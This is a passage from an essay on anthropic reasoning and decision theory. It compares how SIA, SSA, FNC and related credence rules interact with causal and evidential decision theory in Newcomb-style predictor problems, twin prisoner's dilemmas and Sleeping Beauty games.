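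Whether identical simulations count as separate observers matters much less under FNC than under SIA, where the number of observers affects the credences. Suppose the predictor has a 1 per cent chance of running 1,000 simulations that are identical to one another but differ slightly from the real person. Under FNC, the repeated runs add no new chance of matching the reasoner's evidence, so they count as a single simulation and q, the credence in being a simulation, is about 0.0099. SIA gives 0.91 if each run is a separate observer. FNC has an advantage as a theory of belief because it doesn't require counting minds.

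It is less of an advantage for CDT. The theorem that favours SIA is about exact copies, for which FNC gives the halfer's credences. Those credences cost a causal reasoner $200 in the low-stakes case. EDT needs the halfer's credences, so it does well with FNC when the copies are identical. But if their evidence differs slightly and they still choose alike, EDT counts the simulation twice.

### A change of mind you can see coming

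Stuart Armstrong raises the most serious objection to FNC in a post, *Anthropics*. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or many, with equal probability, and all the copies begin with identical evidence. Under FNC, the two possibilities remain equally likely, since someone with your evidence exists in both. Each copy then sees its own long series of random bits. Any particular series is far more likely to occur somewhere if there are many copies, so under FNC many copies are now more probable than one, by a factor of roughly the number of copies.

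You knew from the start that you would see some series of bits, and every series shifts your credence in the same direction. You could therefore predict the shift with certainty. If the copies then forget most of the bits, their credences move back towards their original values.

In the low-stakes case, suppose the simulation begins as an exact copy and each of you then tosses coins independently. Before the first toss, CDT with FNC favours two boxes by $200. After one toss it is indifferent, and after two it favours one box by $77, whatever the results. The chance that your results match corresponds to k in the table. A reasoner who planned to follow their considered credences would have to decide how many coins to toss first.

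Such a reasoner can also lose money. Its credence that the predictor simulates is 0.4 before the tosses and about 0.54 after two of them. If each copy bets on its own account, it would at first think it fair to accept 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the predictor simulates. After the two tosses, it would think it a good deal to buy the ticket back for 53 cents. Every copy that made both trades would lose 13 cents for certain.

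One reader of *Anthropics* replied that this is just the Sleeping Beauty paradox, in which a thirder's credence also changes predictably, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday. Another answer on the page objects that nobody here loses a memory or gets copied between the two moments, which seems right. A thirder can say that Beauty's situation changes when the researchers may have erased a day. In Armstrong's case all the copies exist throughout and remember everything, and SIA favours the larger universe by the same factor from beginning to end. The first reader also suggested that the credences before and after might be answers to slightly different questions. That may be true, but it doesn't settle which credence a person choosing between boxes should use.

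Neal's partial answer is that perfectly identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle, and that assuming them makes a mildly fantastic story about memory loss incoherent. If Beauty's wakings differ from the first moment, her credence starts at 1/3 and stays there. This is a good defence of his answer to Sleeping Beauty. It is weaker for a predictor, because a simulation starts from measurements of the real participant, and the more accurate the measurements are, the longer the two may go without noticing any difference. The defence fails altogether for a program copied exactly.

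A related complaint is that irrelevant details should not matter so much. *Your existence is informative* objects to replacing "I observe this" with "someone observes this", and considers whether adding other things one sees at the same time, such as a table made of blue chipboard, could repair the replacement. Under FNC, a person in a bare white room may have to reach a different conclusion about the predictor than a person in a cluttered room would. Neal would say that real people, even in a white room, always have enough detail for FNC to agree with SIA. But then the agreement depends on details that seem to have nothing to do with the question.

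### Too many observers

FNC also faces the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, because a universe with a trillion times as many observers is usually a trillion times as likely to contain someone with your evidence. Neal replies that if the theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it, imaginary companions who live everywhere would reach the same conclusion as FNC on finding us here. If the theories disagree about size, imagining such companions doesn't help, and Neal doubts that anyone has well-founded prior probabilities for theories like these.

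A predictor that may run a trillion simulations resembles the first case, since every simulated room could contain companions. You may also have good evidence about how likely the predictor is to simulate, so you can't avoid the conclusion by doubting the priors. In the earlier example, with a one in a million chance of a trillion simulations, FNC therefore implies, as SIA does, that you are almost certainly a simulation, provided that the simulations have varied evidence. If all trillion were exact copies of the real participant, the probability that the predictor had run any simulations would stay at one in a million.

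FNC fails in an infinite universe, because someone with exactly your evidence exists whichever theory is true. It then gives you no reason to revise any credence, including those that depend on ordinary scientific measurements. Bostrom's objection to the narrowest reference class applies for the same reason. Neal calculates that a duplicate of your memories is unlikely unless the universe is larger than the part we observe by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30 billion. He recommends ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life, and expects that it will either disappear from a better theory or not affect questions like these. But he accepts that many current cosmological theories imply an infinite universe, so his expectation is not yet enough to defend FNC.

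### Two related ways to assign credence

The philosopher Christopher Meacham's compartmentalised conditionalisation supplies the step that FNC lacks. You rule out every world in which nobody has your present evidence and rescale your credences in the rest. You then divide your credence in each remaining world among the people in it who have that evidence. Dividing it equally gives the formula for q above at every value of k. In the low-stakes case, q is 1/5 if the simulation is an exact copy and 2/7 if its evidence is sure to differ in some detail. The procedure is equivalent to SSA with the narrowest reference class, which is why the halfer who opened their eyes and saw red moved to 2/7. Anyone who adopts it also faces Armstrong's objection.

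A different approach gives observers unequal weights. It borrows from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction in which simpler hypotheses, meaning those that a shorter computer program can express, get higher prior probabilities. Each observer gets a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to pick that observer out of the world. Suppose it takes c more bits to locate the predictor's simulation than to locate the real participant. If you multiply each world's probability by the weights of the observers in it, then with one simulation

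q = p2⁻ᶜ/(1 + p2⁻ᶜ).

When the two are equally easy to find, c = 0 and q is the SIA value. If finding the simulation takes one extra bit, q falls from 2/7 to 1/6 in the low-stakes case, and CDT switches to recommending two boxes. If the simulation is ten bits easier to find, perhaps because it runs on the only large computer in the region, q is above 0.99.

The number of simulations matters much less than it does under SIA. Picking one entry from a list of n takes about log₂n bits, so each simulation gets about 1/n of the weight that a single simulation would have, and their total weight stays about the same. With a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 simulations, q is then about 0.01 instead of 0.91, provided the list is as easy to locate as the real person. This avoids the presumptuous conclusion and gives finite weights even when there are infinitely many observers. But the length of a description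 depends on the programming language, and nothing in the predictor problem indicates which language to use. A difference of one bit is enough to change the recommendation.

Reducing Suffering considers a weighting of this kind as a way to avoid the solipsism that may follow from combining Solomonoff's priors with a physics-based theory of anthropics. It finds that the weighting has counterintuitive consequences of its own. A later addition to the essay proposes that you think of yourself as all your copies at once and use ordinary prior probabilities. On that view, there is no fact about which copy you are, so q has nothing to measure. A causal reasoner would then have to ask what all the copies bring about together, because it could no longer weigh the simulation's choice against the real participant's.

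## Weighting by how far the prediction depends on you

All the belief rules so far limit your credence to observers who share your evidence, and the theorem in favour of SIA covers only exact copies. They leave out a twin who reasons much as you do but wavers more, and a predictor that never runs a copy of anyone. Cooper and colleagues ask whether some reasonable beliefs about your location would lead CDT to endorse the best advance plan in these cases too.

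They suggest that you might identify with a prediction even if nobody ran a simulation to make it. One reason they offer is that whether you might be something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If you are sure that something will act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy. They also warn that CDT may miss the best plan if you don't. Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. A reasoner who considers only locations that match its own evidence can look at its feet and rule out being the other twin.

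### The dependence function

The dependence function F gives the probability F(x) that another party cooperates, given that you cooperate with probability x. For an exact copy, F(x) = x. For a predictor that ignores you, F is constant. For the 75 per cent accurate predictor in the first section, which cooperates by filling the box, F(x) = 1/4 + x/2. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether the link between you and the other party is causal or purely evidential.

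In their framework, a decision problem has four steps:

1. You choose x.
2. The dependence functions fix how likely each party is to cooperate. The real you counts as one of the parties, normally with F(x) = x.
3. The episode passes through a series of situations. Each belongs to one party, who acts there with the probability fixed in step 2, independently of every earlier act.
4. The episode ends and you receive a payoff.

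The best advance plan accounts for all these dependences. CDT evaluates one act at one location, so to apply it you need beliefs about which location you are at and what your act would do there.

### Dorothea and her forgetful twin

Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have been caught robbing a bank, and each must cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she faces the choice at two awakenings. Defecting at either one counts as defection. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence. Her own defection is worth 2 to her whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperating both times is worth 3 to her. CDT without any special beliefs therefore recommends that she defect.

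The twins reason alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability x, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

F(x) = 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³.

If Dorothea cooperates with probability x, Theodora cooperates with probability F(x), which rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Dorothea's plan is worth V(x) = 2(1 − x) + 3F(x)², where F is squared because Theodora has to cooperate twice.

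Theodora's behaviour is exactly what we would see if, at each awakening, she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. So Dorothea can reason as if this were happening:

1. There are three simulations at each of two awakenings, plus Dorothea herself. SIA gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the simulations.
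2. If she is, her act matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2x(1 − x). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. On average, it raises that chance by (4/3)x(1 − x).
3. This earns Dorothea 3 only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(x). The expected gain is therefore 4x(1 − x)F(x).
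4. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2.

CDT therefore values cooperating above defecting by

(6/7) × 4x(1 − x)F(x) − (1/7) × 2 = [24x(1 − x)F(x) − 2]/7.

The expression in square brackets is the slope of V(x), so CDT's figure is the slope divided by the number of choosers, as it was for exact copies. A policy that mixes the two acts is stable where the slope is zero, which happens at two values of x.

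| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Chance that Theodora cooperates at each awakening | Value judged in advance | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | No |

The best plan, cooperating about 88 per cent of the time, is stable, but so is always defecting. If all the simulations are certain to defect, no single one can change the majority, so cooperating only risks losing 2. For the same reason, always cooperating is not stable.

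The policy near 0.36 is the worst possible plan, but CDT still permits it because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The policy is unstable, because if Dorothea expected to cooperate slightly more often, CDT would favour cooperating, and if she expected to cooperate slightly less often, it would favour defecting. With her new beliefs, CDT permits the best plan but doesn't ensure that she adopts it.

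### When simulations can reproduce the dependence

Cooper and colleagues call such a model global because its simulations reproduce F at every value of x. A global model works only for some functions. With a fixed number of independent simulations, the probability of any particular sequence of acts is a product of x's and (1 − x)'s. To get the total probability that the other party cooperates, we multiply each product by the probability of cooperation after that sequence, which can't be negative, and add the results. The total is therefore a polynomial in x and 1 − x with no negative coefficients, and the same must be true of the probability of defecting. Theodora's function qualifies despite its minus sign, because we can rewrite it in this form using x + (1 − x) = 1.

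The function F(x) = 4x(1 − x) is an example that fails. This party always defects if you always defect, but always cooperates if you cooperate exactly half the time. If it relied on N simulations, it would have to defect whenever they all defected, because they all defect when x = 0 and F(0) = 0. At x = 1/2 the simulations all defect with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the party would sometimes defect there, which contradicts F(1/2) = 1.

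In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug before she chooses. With probability 0.2 it confuses her and she acts at random, so she cooperates with probability 0.8x + 0.1. Theodora has the same overall chance of cooperating at both awakenings, which means that at each one

F(x) = √(0.8x + 0.1).

The best plan is now to try to cooperate every time, which is worth 2.9, compared with 2.1 for trying to defect every time. But a square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour exactly.

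A limiting model avoids this problem. Suppose Theodora runs N simulations at each awakening, observes what fraction of them cooperate, and applies F to that fraction. If three out of four cooperate, she cooperates with probability F(0.75). If F is continuous, this approximation approaches F(x) at every x as N grows. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best plans of the approximate problems then approach the best plans of the real one. In the drug case, cooperating is worth about 0.8/(2N + 1) more than defecting under CDT. This difference is positive once N is large enough, so always cooperating becomes the only stable policy.

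The limiting model has two drawbacks. First, Dorothea's credence that she is the real Dorothea is 1/(2N + 1), so the more accurate her model becomes, the closer she gets to certainty that she is a simulation. Second, the stable policies depend on the choice of approximation. We can add tiny ripples to F to construct a series of ever closer approximations in which almost any policy we like is stable. Only the best plan has stable policies approaching it in every series of approximations.

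The local model avoids both problems. Under CDT you consider only changes to a single act, so the simulations need to match F only near the policy you expect to follow. This is possible exactly when F is differentiable. Suppose Dorothea expects to cooperate every time. She can imagine that Theodora runs one simulation at each awakening and cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea then has a credence of 2/3 that she is a simulation. Because of the drug, her intention counts only 80 per cent of the time, so by cooperating she gains 1.2 if she is a simulation and loses 1.6 if she isn't. Her expected gain is about 0.27, so always cooperating is stable.

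This model is badly wrong about large changes. It implies that if Dorothea always defected, Theodora would still cooperate at each awakening with probability 0.527, but the true figure is 0.316. Cooper and colleagues accept this because CDT never compares whole policies. But the imagined simulations now depend on the policy Dorothea expects to follow, so she has to treat that policy as evidence about which simulations are running, though not as their cause.

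### Weights in place of simulations

Cooper and colleagues also give a belief rule that does not mention simulations. It weights each location by how strongly the behaviour there responds to yours. They call this rule "generalised generalised thirding" ("generalised thirding" is their name for SIA).

With two acts, the rule assigns three numbers to each party. The first is a weight w. The others are c, the probability that the party cooperates if you are at its location and cooperate, and d, the probability that it cooperates if you are there and defect. They must satisfy two conditions:

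- w(c − d) = F′(x), where F′(x) is the slope of F at your policy. The weight times the effect of your act must equal the party's actual responsiveness to you.
- xc + (1 − x)d = F(x). If you follow your policy at that location, the party must behave as it actually does.

Your credence in being at a location is its party's weight times the expected number of times the location occurs, divided by the sum of these products over all locations. A party that ignores you has F′(x) = 0 and can have a weight of zero, which makes you certain you are not that party. An exact copy can have a weight of 1, and if every party is an exact copy with this weight, the rule reduces to SIA.

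To see why the rule works, suppose that location i occurs vᵢ times on average and that it is worth Gᵢ to you for the party there to cooperate. Your own act at that location is then worth (cᵢ − dᵢ)Gᵢ. Averaging over your credences gives

Σwᵢvᵢ(cᵢ − dᵢ)Gᵢ / Σwᵢvᵢ = ΣvᵢFᵢ′(x)Gᵢ / Σwᵢvᵢ.

The numerator of the right-hand fraction is the slope of the plan's value, since it adds up the value of each party's change in behaviour. The denominator is positive unless every party ignores you. So CDT again favours cooperating exactly when more cooperation would improve the plan, and the best advance plan is always stable if the dependence functions are differentiable.

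In the drug case, Cooper and colleagues give Theodora a weight of 2 at each of her two awakenings and Dorothea a weight of 0.8. Dorothea's credence that she is Dorothea is therefore 0.8/4.8 = 1/6, and her credence that she is at one of Theodora's awakenings is 5/6. Suppose she expects to cooperate every time. If she is at one of Theodora's awakenings, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. Her expected gain from cooperating is (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6, so she should cooperate.

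The weight of 0.8 satisfies the rule's conditions only if we treat the clear-headed Dorothea and the confused Dorothea as two separate locations, the first of which occurs 80 per cent of the time. If we treat them as one location, the weight must be higher. A weight of 1 gives credences of 1/5 and 4/5 and a gain of 0.16, and the recommendation stays the same.

### Idle simulations

More than one set of weights satisfies the conditions, because you can always raise a party's weight if you reduce the effect of your act there to match. In the simulation models, this means adding simulations that the other party runs and then ignores. Suppose that in the first version of the story, Theodora runs a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignores it. Dorothea's credence that she is simulated rises from 6/7 to 8/9, but she is less likely to be a simulation that Theodora uses. CDT's figure is the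 same slope divided by 9 instead of 7. It is zero at the same values of x and has the same sign elsewhere, so the stable policies don't change.

The table shows the range of beliefs that support always cooperating in the drug case.

| How Dorothea thinks about Theodora | Credence that she is the real Dorothea | CDT's expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| One local simulation at each awakening | 1/3 | 0.27 |
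| Weight of 2 at each awakening, with Dorothea's own weight at 1 | 1/5 | 0.16 |
| Weight of 2 at each awakening, with Dorothea's own weight at 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 simulations at each awakening | 1/2,001 | 0.0004 |

A party's weight has a lower limit because c and d must be probabilities. In the first version of the story, if Dorothea follows the best plan and her own weight is fixed at 1, her credence that she is at one of Theodora's awakenings can range from about 0.47 to just under 1.

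A weight is also not always a number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues construct a function for which a weight of 2 is enough at x = 1/2, but no model that averages two simulations or fewer can match the function there. With that weight, c = 1 and d = 0, so your act alone would settle what the other party does, but two simulations can't each settle it alone.

### Predictors that copy nobody

F can describe any statistical link, so the method also applies to predictors that don't simulate anyone. Suppose a predictor is right with probability R whichever choice you make, and its chance of filling the box rises linearly with x. Then F has a slope of 2R − 1, and under CDT, someone with these beliefs should take one box whenever (2R − 1)M exceeds T, the same condition as under EDT. A causal reasoner would therefore take one box even with the predictor that sorts people into categories and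 is right 77 per cent of the time.

Neal recommends taking both boxes in that case. A table of statistics about people from your home town isn't conscious, so on his view you can be certain you are not the prediction, however well it matches your choice. Cooper and colleagues' proposal to identify with anything that functions as you do is more plausible for a detailed model of your reasoning than for a table, which doesn't do anything like your deliberation.

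Someone who accepts the proposal also needs to say which cases it applies to. In the smoking lesion problem, your policy on smoking is evidence about whether you have the lesion, so we could define a dependence function for the lesion too. With the matching weights, CDT would advise against smoking if the statistical link were strong enough, even though smoking does no harm. Most causal reasoners would regard that as a mistake. The natural reply is that a lesion doesn't choose anything, so you couldn't be in its position. But this reply relies on a judgement about what sort of thing you could be, which the dependence function alone doesn't provide.

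Other writers have tried to get CDT to one-box by treating your decision as an abstract fact that determines both your act and the prediction. Cooper and colleagues' approach is closer to ordinary causal reasoning, because at any one location you influence either your real act or the prediction, but never both.

### Where the method fails

All these results assume that the parties randomise independently. A game called the adversarial offer shows why they need this assumption. You can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor has already simulated you once and put $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take. If the simulation declined, the predictor put the $3 in a random box.

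If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best plan is to pick a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average and is stable. If the two coins always land the same way, you will always choose the box that the simulation chose and find it empty, so the best plan is to decline. But if you expect the simulation to decline, there is $3 in a random box, and paying $1 for an even chance of it is a good bet. If you are the simulation, your act makes no difference, because the real you will decline anyway. So any credence that you are real leads CDT to take a box. Expecting the simulation to do something else doesn't help, because taking the box it is less likely to have taken is always better for the real you than declining.

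A variant of this game explains why the simulations in these models reveal single acts rather than whole policies. The predictor runs four simulations and puts money in a box only if they all do the same thing. The best plan is to take a box about 5 per cent of the time and, when you do, to choose one particular box about 79 per cent of the time. CDT can endorse this plan if you think you might be one of four simulations, each performing one act. If you instead imagine that the predictor reads your probabilities directly, you would want to switch to always taking the less likely box, whether you were real or simulated, so the plan would not be stable.

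The method also fails when the dependence is discontinuous. Suppose that you have a bottle of wine, and that yesterday a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance at all that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and leaving the bottle alone is worth 0. The best plan is never to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no belief rule can make this plan stable under CDT if it meets two conditions:

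- It is *faithful*. If an exact copy of you has some chance of existing, you give some credence to being that copy, and you think that choosing an act there makes the copy more likely to perform it.
- It is not *fanciful*. You give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

Suppose you expect never to drink. If you are at the predictor's location, it doesn't matter whether you poison the wine, because nobody will drink it. If you are the real person, the wine is certainly good, because under your policy there is no chance of a poisoned bottle. Faithfulness requires some credence that you are the real person, who does better by drinking. So CDT favours drinking, and the plan never to drink is not stable.

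The proof for exact copies holds even if we ignore the possibility that two choices change at once. That possibility matters here because even a one in a billion chance of drinking makes the poisoning certain. A causal reasoner who considers one location at a time never accounts for the poisoning and the drinking happening together.

Both conditions seem reasonable, and dropping the second isn't enough to save the method. Cooper and colleagues consider parties whose F follows x in a staircase of many small steps. Your position on a step makes no difference, so every policy on that step is best for a range of payoffs. Your beliefs aren't allowed to vary with the payoffs, so a rule that endorsed the best plan throughout that range would have to treat your act as having no effect. It would then endorse every mixture of the two acts.

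### Whether these are still beliefs

An obvious worry is that Cooper and colleagues start with the choice they want and work backwards to beliefs that produce it. They reply that they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies themselves. They require a belief rule to ignore the payoffs, so Dorothea can't raise her credence that she is simulated because a shorter sentence depends on it. They also compare the result to an equilibrium in which your beliefs are correct about the effects of small changes to your policy, and your policy is the best response to those beliefs.

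The staircase result depends on the ban on using payoffs. Without it, one could choose beliefs case by case according to what was at stake. But the ban still leaves a great deal open, because only the product of the weight and the effect has to match the facts. Dorothea knows that Theodora is a person in another room who runs no simulations. If Dorothea imagines three simulations at each awakening, her credence that she is the real Dorothea is 1/7, and if she imagines four, it is 1/9. No fact about either twin makes one figure more accurate.

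If the predictor really runs copies, you might be an idle simulation, and SIA has a definite number of choosers to count, so the credences can be beliefs in the ordinary sense. For Theodora, they are more accurately treated as a way to make CDT account for a dependence it would otherwise ignore. Conitzer had already warned against concluding that beliefs about one's location are correct because they lead to sensible choices, and the range of credences open to Dorothea is a good reason for that caution.

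*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) goes further and argues that no way of assigning credences purely about one's location is ever rationally compelling. Adlam writes that, from a practical point of view, such credences "simply encode our pragmatic goals". That describes Dorothea's position well. The claim is more controversial for someone who knows that a predictor has run exactly one copy, where SIA and SSA both give a credence of 1/2 whatever the person hopes to gain.

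## When the number of simulations is uncertain

Dorothea could choose how many simulations to imagine, but a real predictor runs a definite number of copies of you, possibly zero, and you may not know how many. SIA and SSA then give different credences, and sometimes the difference changes what you should do. Neal avoids the problem by assuming that participants know how the predictor works. The thresholds below extend the coin-toss example from Cooper and colleagues. They follow by simple arithmetic from the definitions of SIA and SSA, assuming no outsiders in SSA's reference class.

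### Two belief rules and two decision theories

Suppose first that the predictor runs one simulation with probability p and otherwise runs none. The best advance plan is to take one box if p exceeds T/M.

You might be any of three people. A belief rule sets how much weight to give each possibility, and a decision theory determines how much you gain by one-boxing if you are that person. As before, CDT holds your other copies' choices fixed, while EDT assumes that those copies all switch with you.

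| Who you might be | SIA weight | SSA weight | Gain under CDT | Gain under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and the predictor simulates | p | p/2 | −T | M − T |
| The simulation | p | p/2 | M | M − T |
| Real, and the predictor doesn't simulate | 1 − p | 1 − p | −T | −T |

To combine a rule with a theory, multiply each weight by the matching gain and add up the results:

- CDT with SIA: pM − pT − (1 − p)T = pM − T.
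- CDT with SSA: pM/2 − pT/2 − (1 − p)T = [pM − (2 − p)T]/2.
- EDT with SSA: p(M − T) − (1 − p)T = pM − T.
- EDT with SIA: 2p(M − T) − (1 − p)T = p(2M − T) − T.

The SIA totals still need dividing by 1 + p, the sum of the SIA weights, but this doesn't change their signs. Each pairing recommends taking one box when its total is positive. The last two columns give the verdicts in the low-stakes case, where M = $3,000 and T = $1,000.

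| | One box if p exceeds | Usual stakes | Low stakes | Boxes at p = 0.25 | Boxes at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best advance plan | T/M | 0.1% | 1/3 | Two | One |
| CDT with SIA | T/M | 0.1% | 1/3 | Two | One |
| EDT with SSA | T/M | 0.1% | 1/3 | Two | One |
| CDT with SSA | 2T/(M + T) | 0.2% | 1/2 | Two | Two |
| EDT with SIA | T/(2M − T) | 0.05% | 1/5 | One | One |

CDT with SSA cooperates too rarely, and EDT with SIA cooperates too often. In the low-stakes case, CDT with SSA wrongly recommends taking both boxes whenever p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and EDT with SIA wrongly recommends taking only one whenever p is between 1/5 and 1/3.

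At the usual stakes, a causal reasoner's choice depends on the belief rule only if p, the chance that the predictor simulates the reasoner, is between about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Hardly anyone could estimate p that precisely. In this range, a halfer who wrongly takes both boxes also gives up only pM − T, which is less than $1,000.

### More simulations, less cooperation

The disagreement becomes much more serious if the predictor might run many simulations. Suppose that with probability p it runs n of them, picks one at random and follows that one's choice. This predictor is exactly as accurate as one that runs a single simulation. The real person's prospects are the same too, so the best advance plan is still to take one box when pM exceeds T. (A predictor that followed the majority would be different, because the effect of each simulation's choice would then depend on the others.)

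Under SIA, you are a simulation with probability pn/(1 + pn), and if you are, there is a 1/n chance that the predictor follows you. CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

[pn/(1 + pn)] × (M/n) − T/(1 + pn) = (pM − T)/(1 + pn).

The number of simulations changes the size of this figure but not its sign, so CDT with SIA agrees with the best plan for every n.

Under SSA, you are a simulation with probability pn/(n + 1), and the same calculation gives

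[pM − (1 + n(1 − p))T]/(n + 1).

CDT with SSA therefore recommends one box only if pM exceeds (1 + n(1 − p))T. Unless p is 1, the right-hand side grows with the number of simulations, n. At the usual stakes with p = 1/2, CDT with SSA is indifferent when n = 998 and recommends two boxes when n is larger.

EDT with SSA also agrees with the best plan for every n, as the earlier proof implies. EDT with SIA recommends one box if p exceeds T/[(n + 1)M − nT], a threshold that falls as n grows. The table shows how far the two mismatched pairings move from the correct threshold of 0.1 per cent at the usual stakes.

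| Simulations, if there are any (n) | CDT with SSA takes one box if p exceeds | EDT with SIA takes one box if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.0000001% |

A causal reasoner that uses SSA cooperates less when there are more simulations, because its choice affects the prize only if it is the one simulation that the predictor follows. At p = 1/2, increasing the number of simulations from one to a thousand lowers its credence that it is that simulation from 1/4 to about 1/2,000, even though its credence that it is a simulation at all rises from 1/4 to almost 1/2.

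SSA gives the simulating world a fixed total weight of p and divides it among n + 1 choosers, so each extra simulation reduces the weight of the simulation that counts. It also reduces the weight of the real person in that world, but the real person in the other world, who can only lose by taking one box, keeps a weight of 1 − p however large n is. Conitzer makes the general point that halfers who follow CDT give too little weight to each waking in a world that contains many.

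Under SIA, the simulation whose choice the predictor uses has weight p and the real person has total weight 1, whatever n is. The extra simulations also have weight, but the predictor ignores their choices, so they don't affect the comparison.

Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin and runs 1,000 simulations if it lands heads. According to CDT with SSA, two-boxing is better by about $1, but judged in advance, it is worse by $499,000. EDT with SIA can never make a mistake this expensive, because wrongly taking one box loses at most the guaranteed $1,000.

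A halfer can avoid this result by widening the reference class, and in this example adding one person who never faces the boxes is enough. In the world without simulations, the real person then shares that world's weight with the outsider and has half as much as before, so CDT recommends taking one box by a wide margin. But it is hard to see why the existence of one uninvolved person should be worth $499,000 to someone choosing between boxes.

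### The expected number and the chance of any

More generally, the predictor might run any number of simulations, with some probability for each number. Write E[…] for the average over these possibilities. Then

q = E[n]/(1 + E[n]) under SIA, and

q = E[n/(n + 1)] under SSA.

Under SIA, your credence that you are a simulation depends only on the expected number of simulations, while under SSA it depends mainly on the chance that there are any. The fraction n/(n + 1) is 0 when there are no simulations, and at least 1/2 but less than 1 when there are any. So under SSA, q is at least half the chance that the predictor simulates, but less than that chance.

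Each predictor in the next table runs one simulation on average and, if it runs any, follows one chosen at random. The gains from one-boxing are for the low-stakes case.

| What the predictor does | q under SIA | q under SSA | Gain judged in advance | Gain under CDT with SIA | Gain under CDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs one simulation | 1/2 | 1/2 | +$2,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
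| Has a 50% chance of running two | 1/2 | 1/3 | +$500 | +$250 | −$167 |
| Has a 1% chance of running 100 | 1/2 | 0.01 | −$970 | −$485 | −$990 |

Under SIA, you are equally likely to be a simulation in all three cases, yet CDT recommends one box for the first two predictors and two boxes for the third, because each of the third predictor's simulations has only a 1 per cent chance of being the one the predictor follows. The earlier rule that a causal reasoner should take one box when q exceeds T/(M + T) therefore works only when there is at most one simulation. With more, you have to compare your credence in being the simulation the predictor follows with your credence in being the real person.

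This also limits the damage from SIA's most notorious implication. When the predictor has a one in a million chance of running a trillion simulations, SIA makes you 99.9999 per cent sure that you are a simulation. That belief may be presumptuous, but CDT with SIA still correctly recommends two boxes. If you are one of a trillion simulations, the chance that your choice counts is one in a trillion. At the usual stakes, pM is only $1, far less than the sure sum.

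If you follow EDT and accept SIA, you are almost certain that the predictor has run a trillion simulations, and you treat your choice as evidence of what all of them do. One-boxing then seems about $999,000 better, even though it is $999 worse when judged in advance.

CDT with SIA has a milder peculiarity in this case. It correctly recommends two-boxing but values it only about a tenth of a cent above one-boxing, so the choice will hardly seem to matter to a causal reasoner. The difference is this small because CDT with SIA divides the plan's gain by the expected number of choosers, which is about a million.

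### When extra copies make SSA too cooperative

Whether a causal reasoner with SSA is too reluctant to cooperate depends on which possible world has more choosers. It isn't too reluctant if the predictor puts the extra choosers in the world where nobody's choice affects the prize.

Suppose that in the low-stakes case the predictor has a 25 per cent chance of running one simulation and following it. Otherwise it runs nine simulations, perhaps to test its equipment, but ignores them and tosses a coin. The best plan is to take both boxes, since pM is $750 and the sure sum is $1,000. Under SSA, your credence is 0.125 that you are the simulation that counts and 0.125 + 0.75/10, or 0.2, that you are the real person. CDT then values one-boxing above two-boxing by 0.125 × $3,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $175, so it wrongly recommends taking one box. This happens because SSA divides the credence in the nine-simulation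 case equally among ten candidates, and only one of them is the real person, who would lose by taking one box. Under SIA, CDT favours two boxes by about $31.

On the other hand, not knowing the number of simulations does not change CDT's recommendation if you know that the predictor always bases its prediction on exactly one of them. Suppose it is equally likely to run one simulation or nine. The probability q that you are simulated is 5/6 under SIA and 0.7 under SSA. But in either world there is one real person and one simulation that determines the prediction, and both rules give these two equal weight. Under both, CDT recommends one box whenever the prize is larger than the sure sum.

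So SSA misleads a causal reasoner only if the number of choosers is correlated with whether the predictor acts on any of their choices. The correlation is very strong if the predictor runs simulations only when it intends to use the results, because then there are no simulations in the world where the choice doesn't affect what the predictor does.

### The same errors in Sleeping Beauty games

Most published examples with a varying number of choosers concern wakings, and they show the same two errors. Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Left pays 3 after heads, each press of Right pays 2 after tails, and the other presses pay nothing. Before the coin is flipped, always pressing Right has an expected payoff of 2, and always pressing Left has 1.5. On waking, a halfer who follows CDT values Left at 1.5 and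 Right at 1, so presses Left. A thirder values Left at 1 and Right at 4/3, so presses Right.

If Left pays 5 after heads, the best plan is to press Left, which has an expected payoff of 2.5 in advance. Thirders who follow CDT press Left, but thirders who follow EDT still press Right. Those who follow EDT multiply a credence of 2/3 in tails by a payoff of 4 for the two wakings together and get 8/3 for Right, compared with 5/3 for Left.

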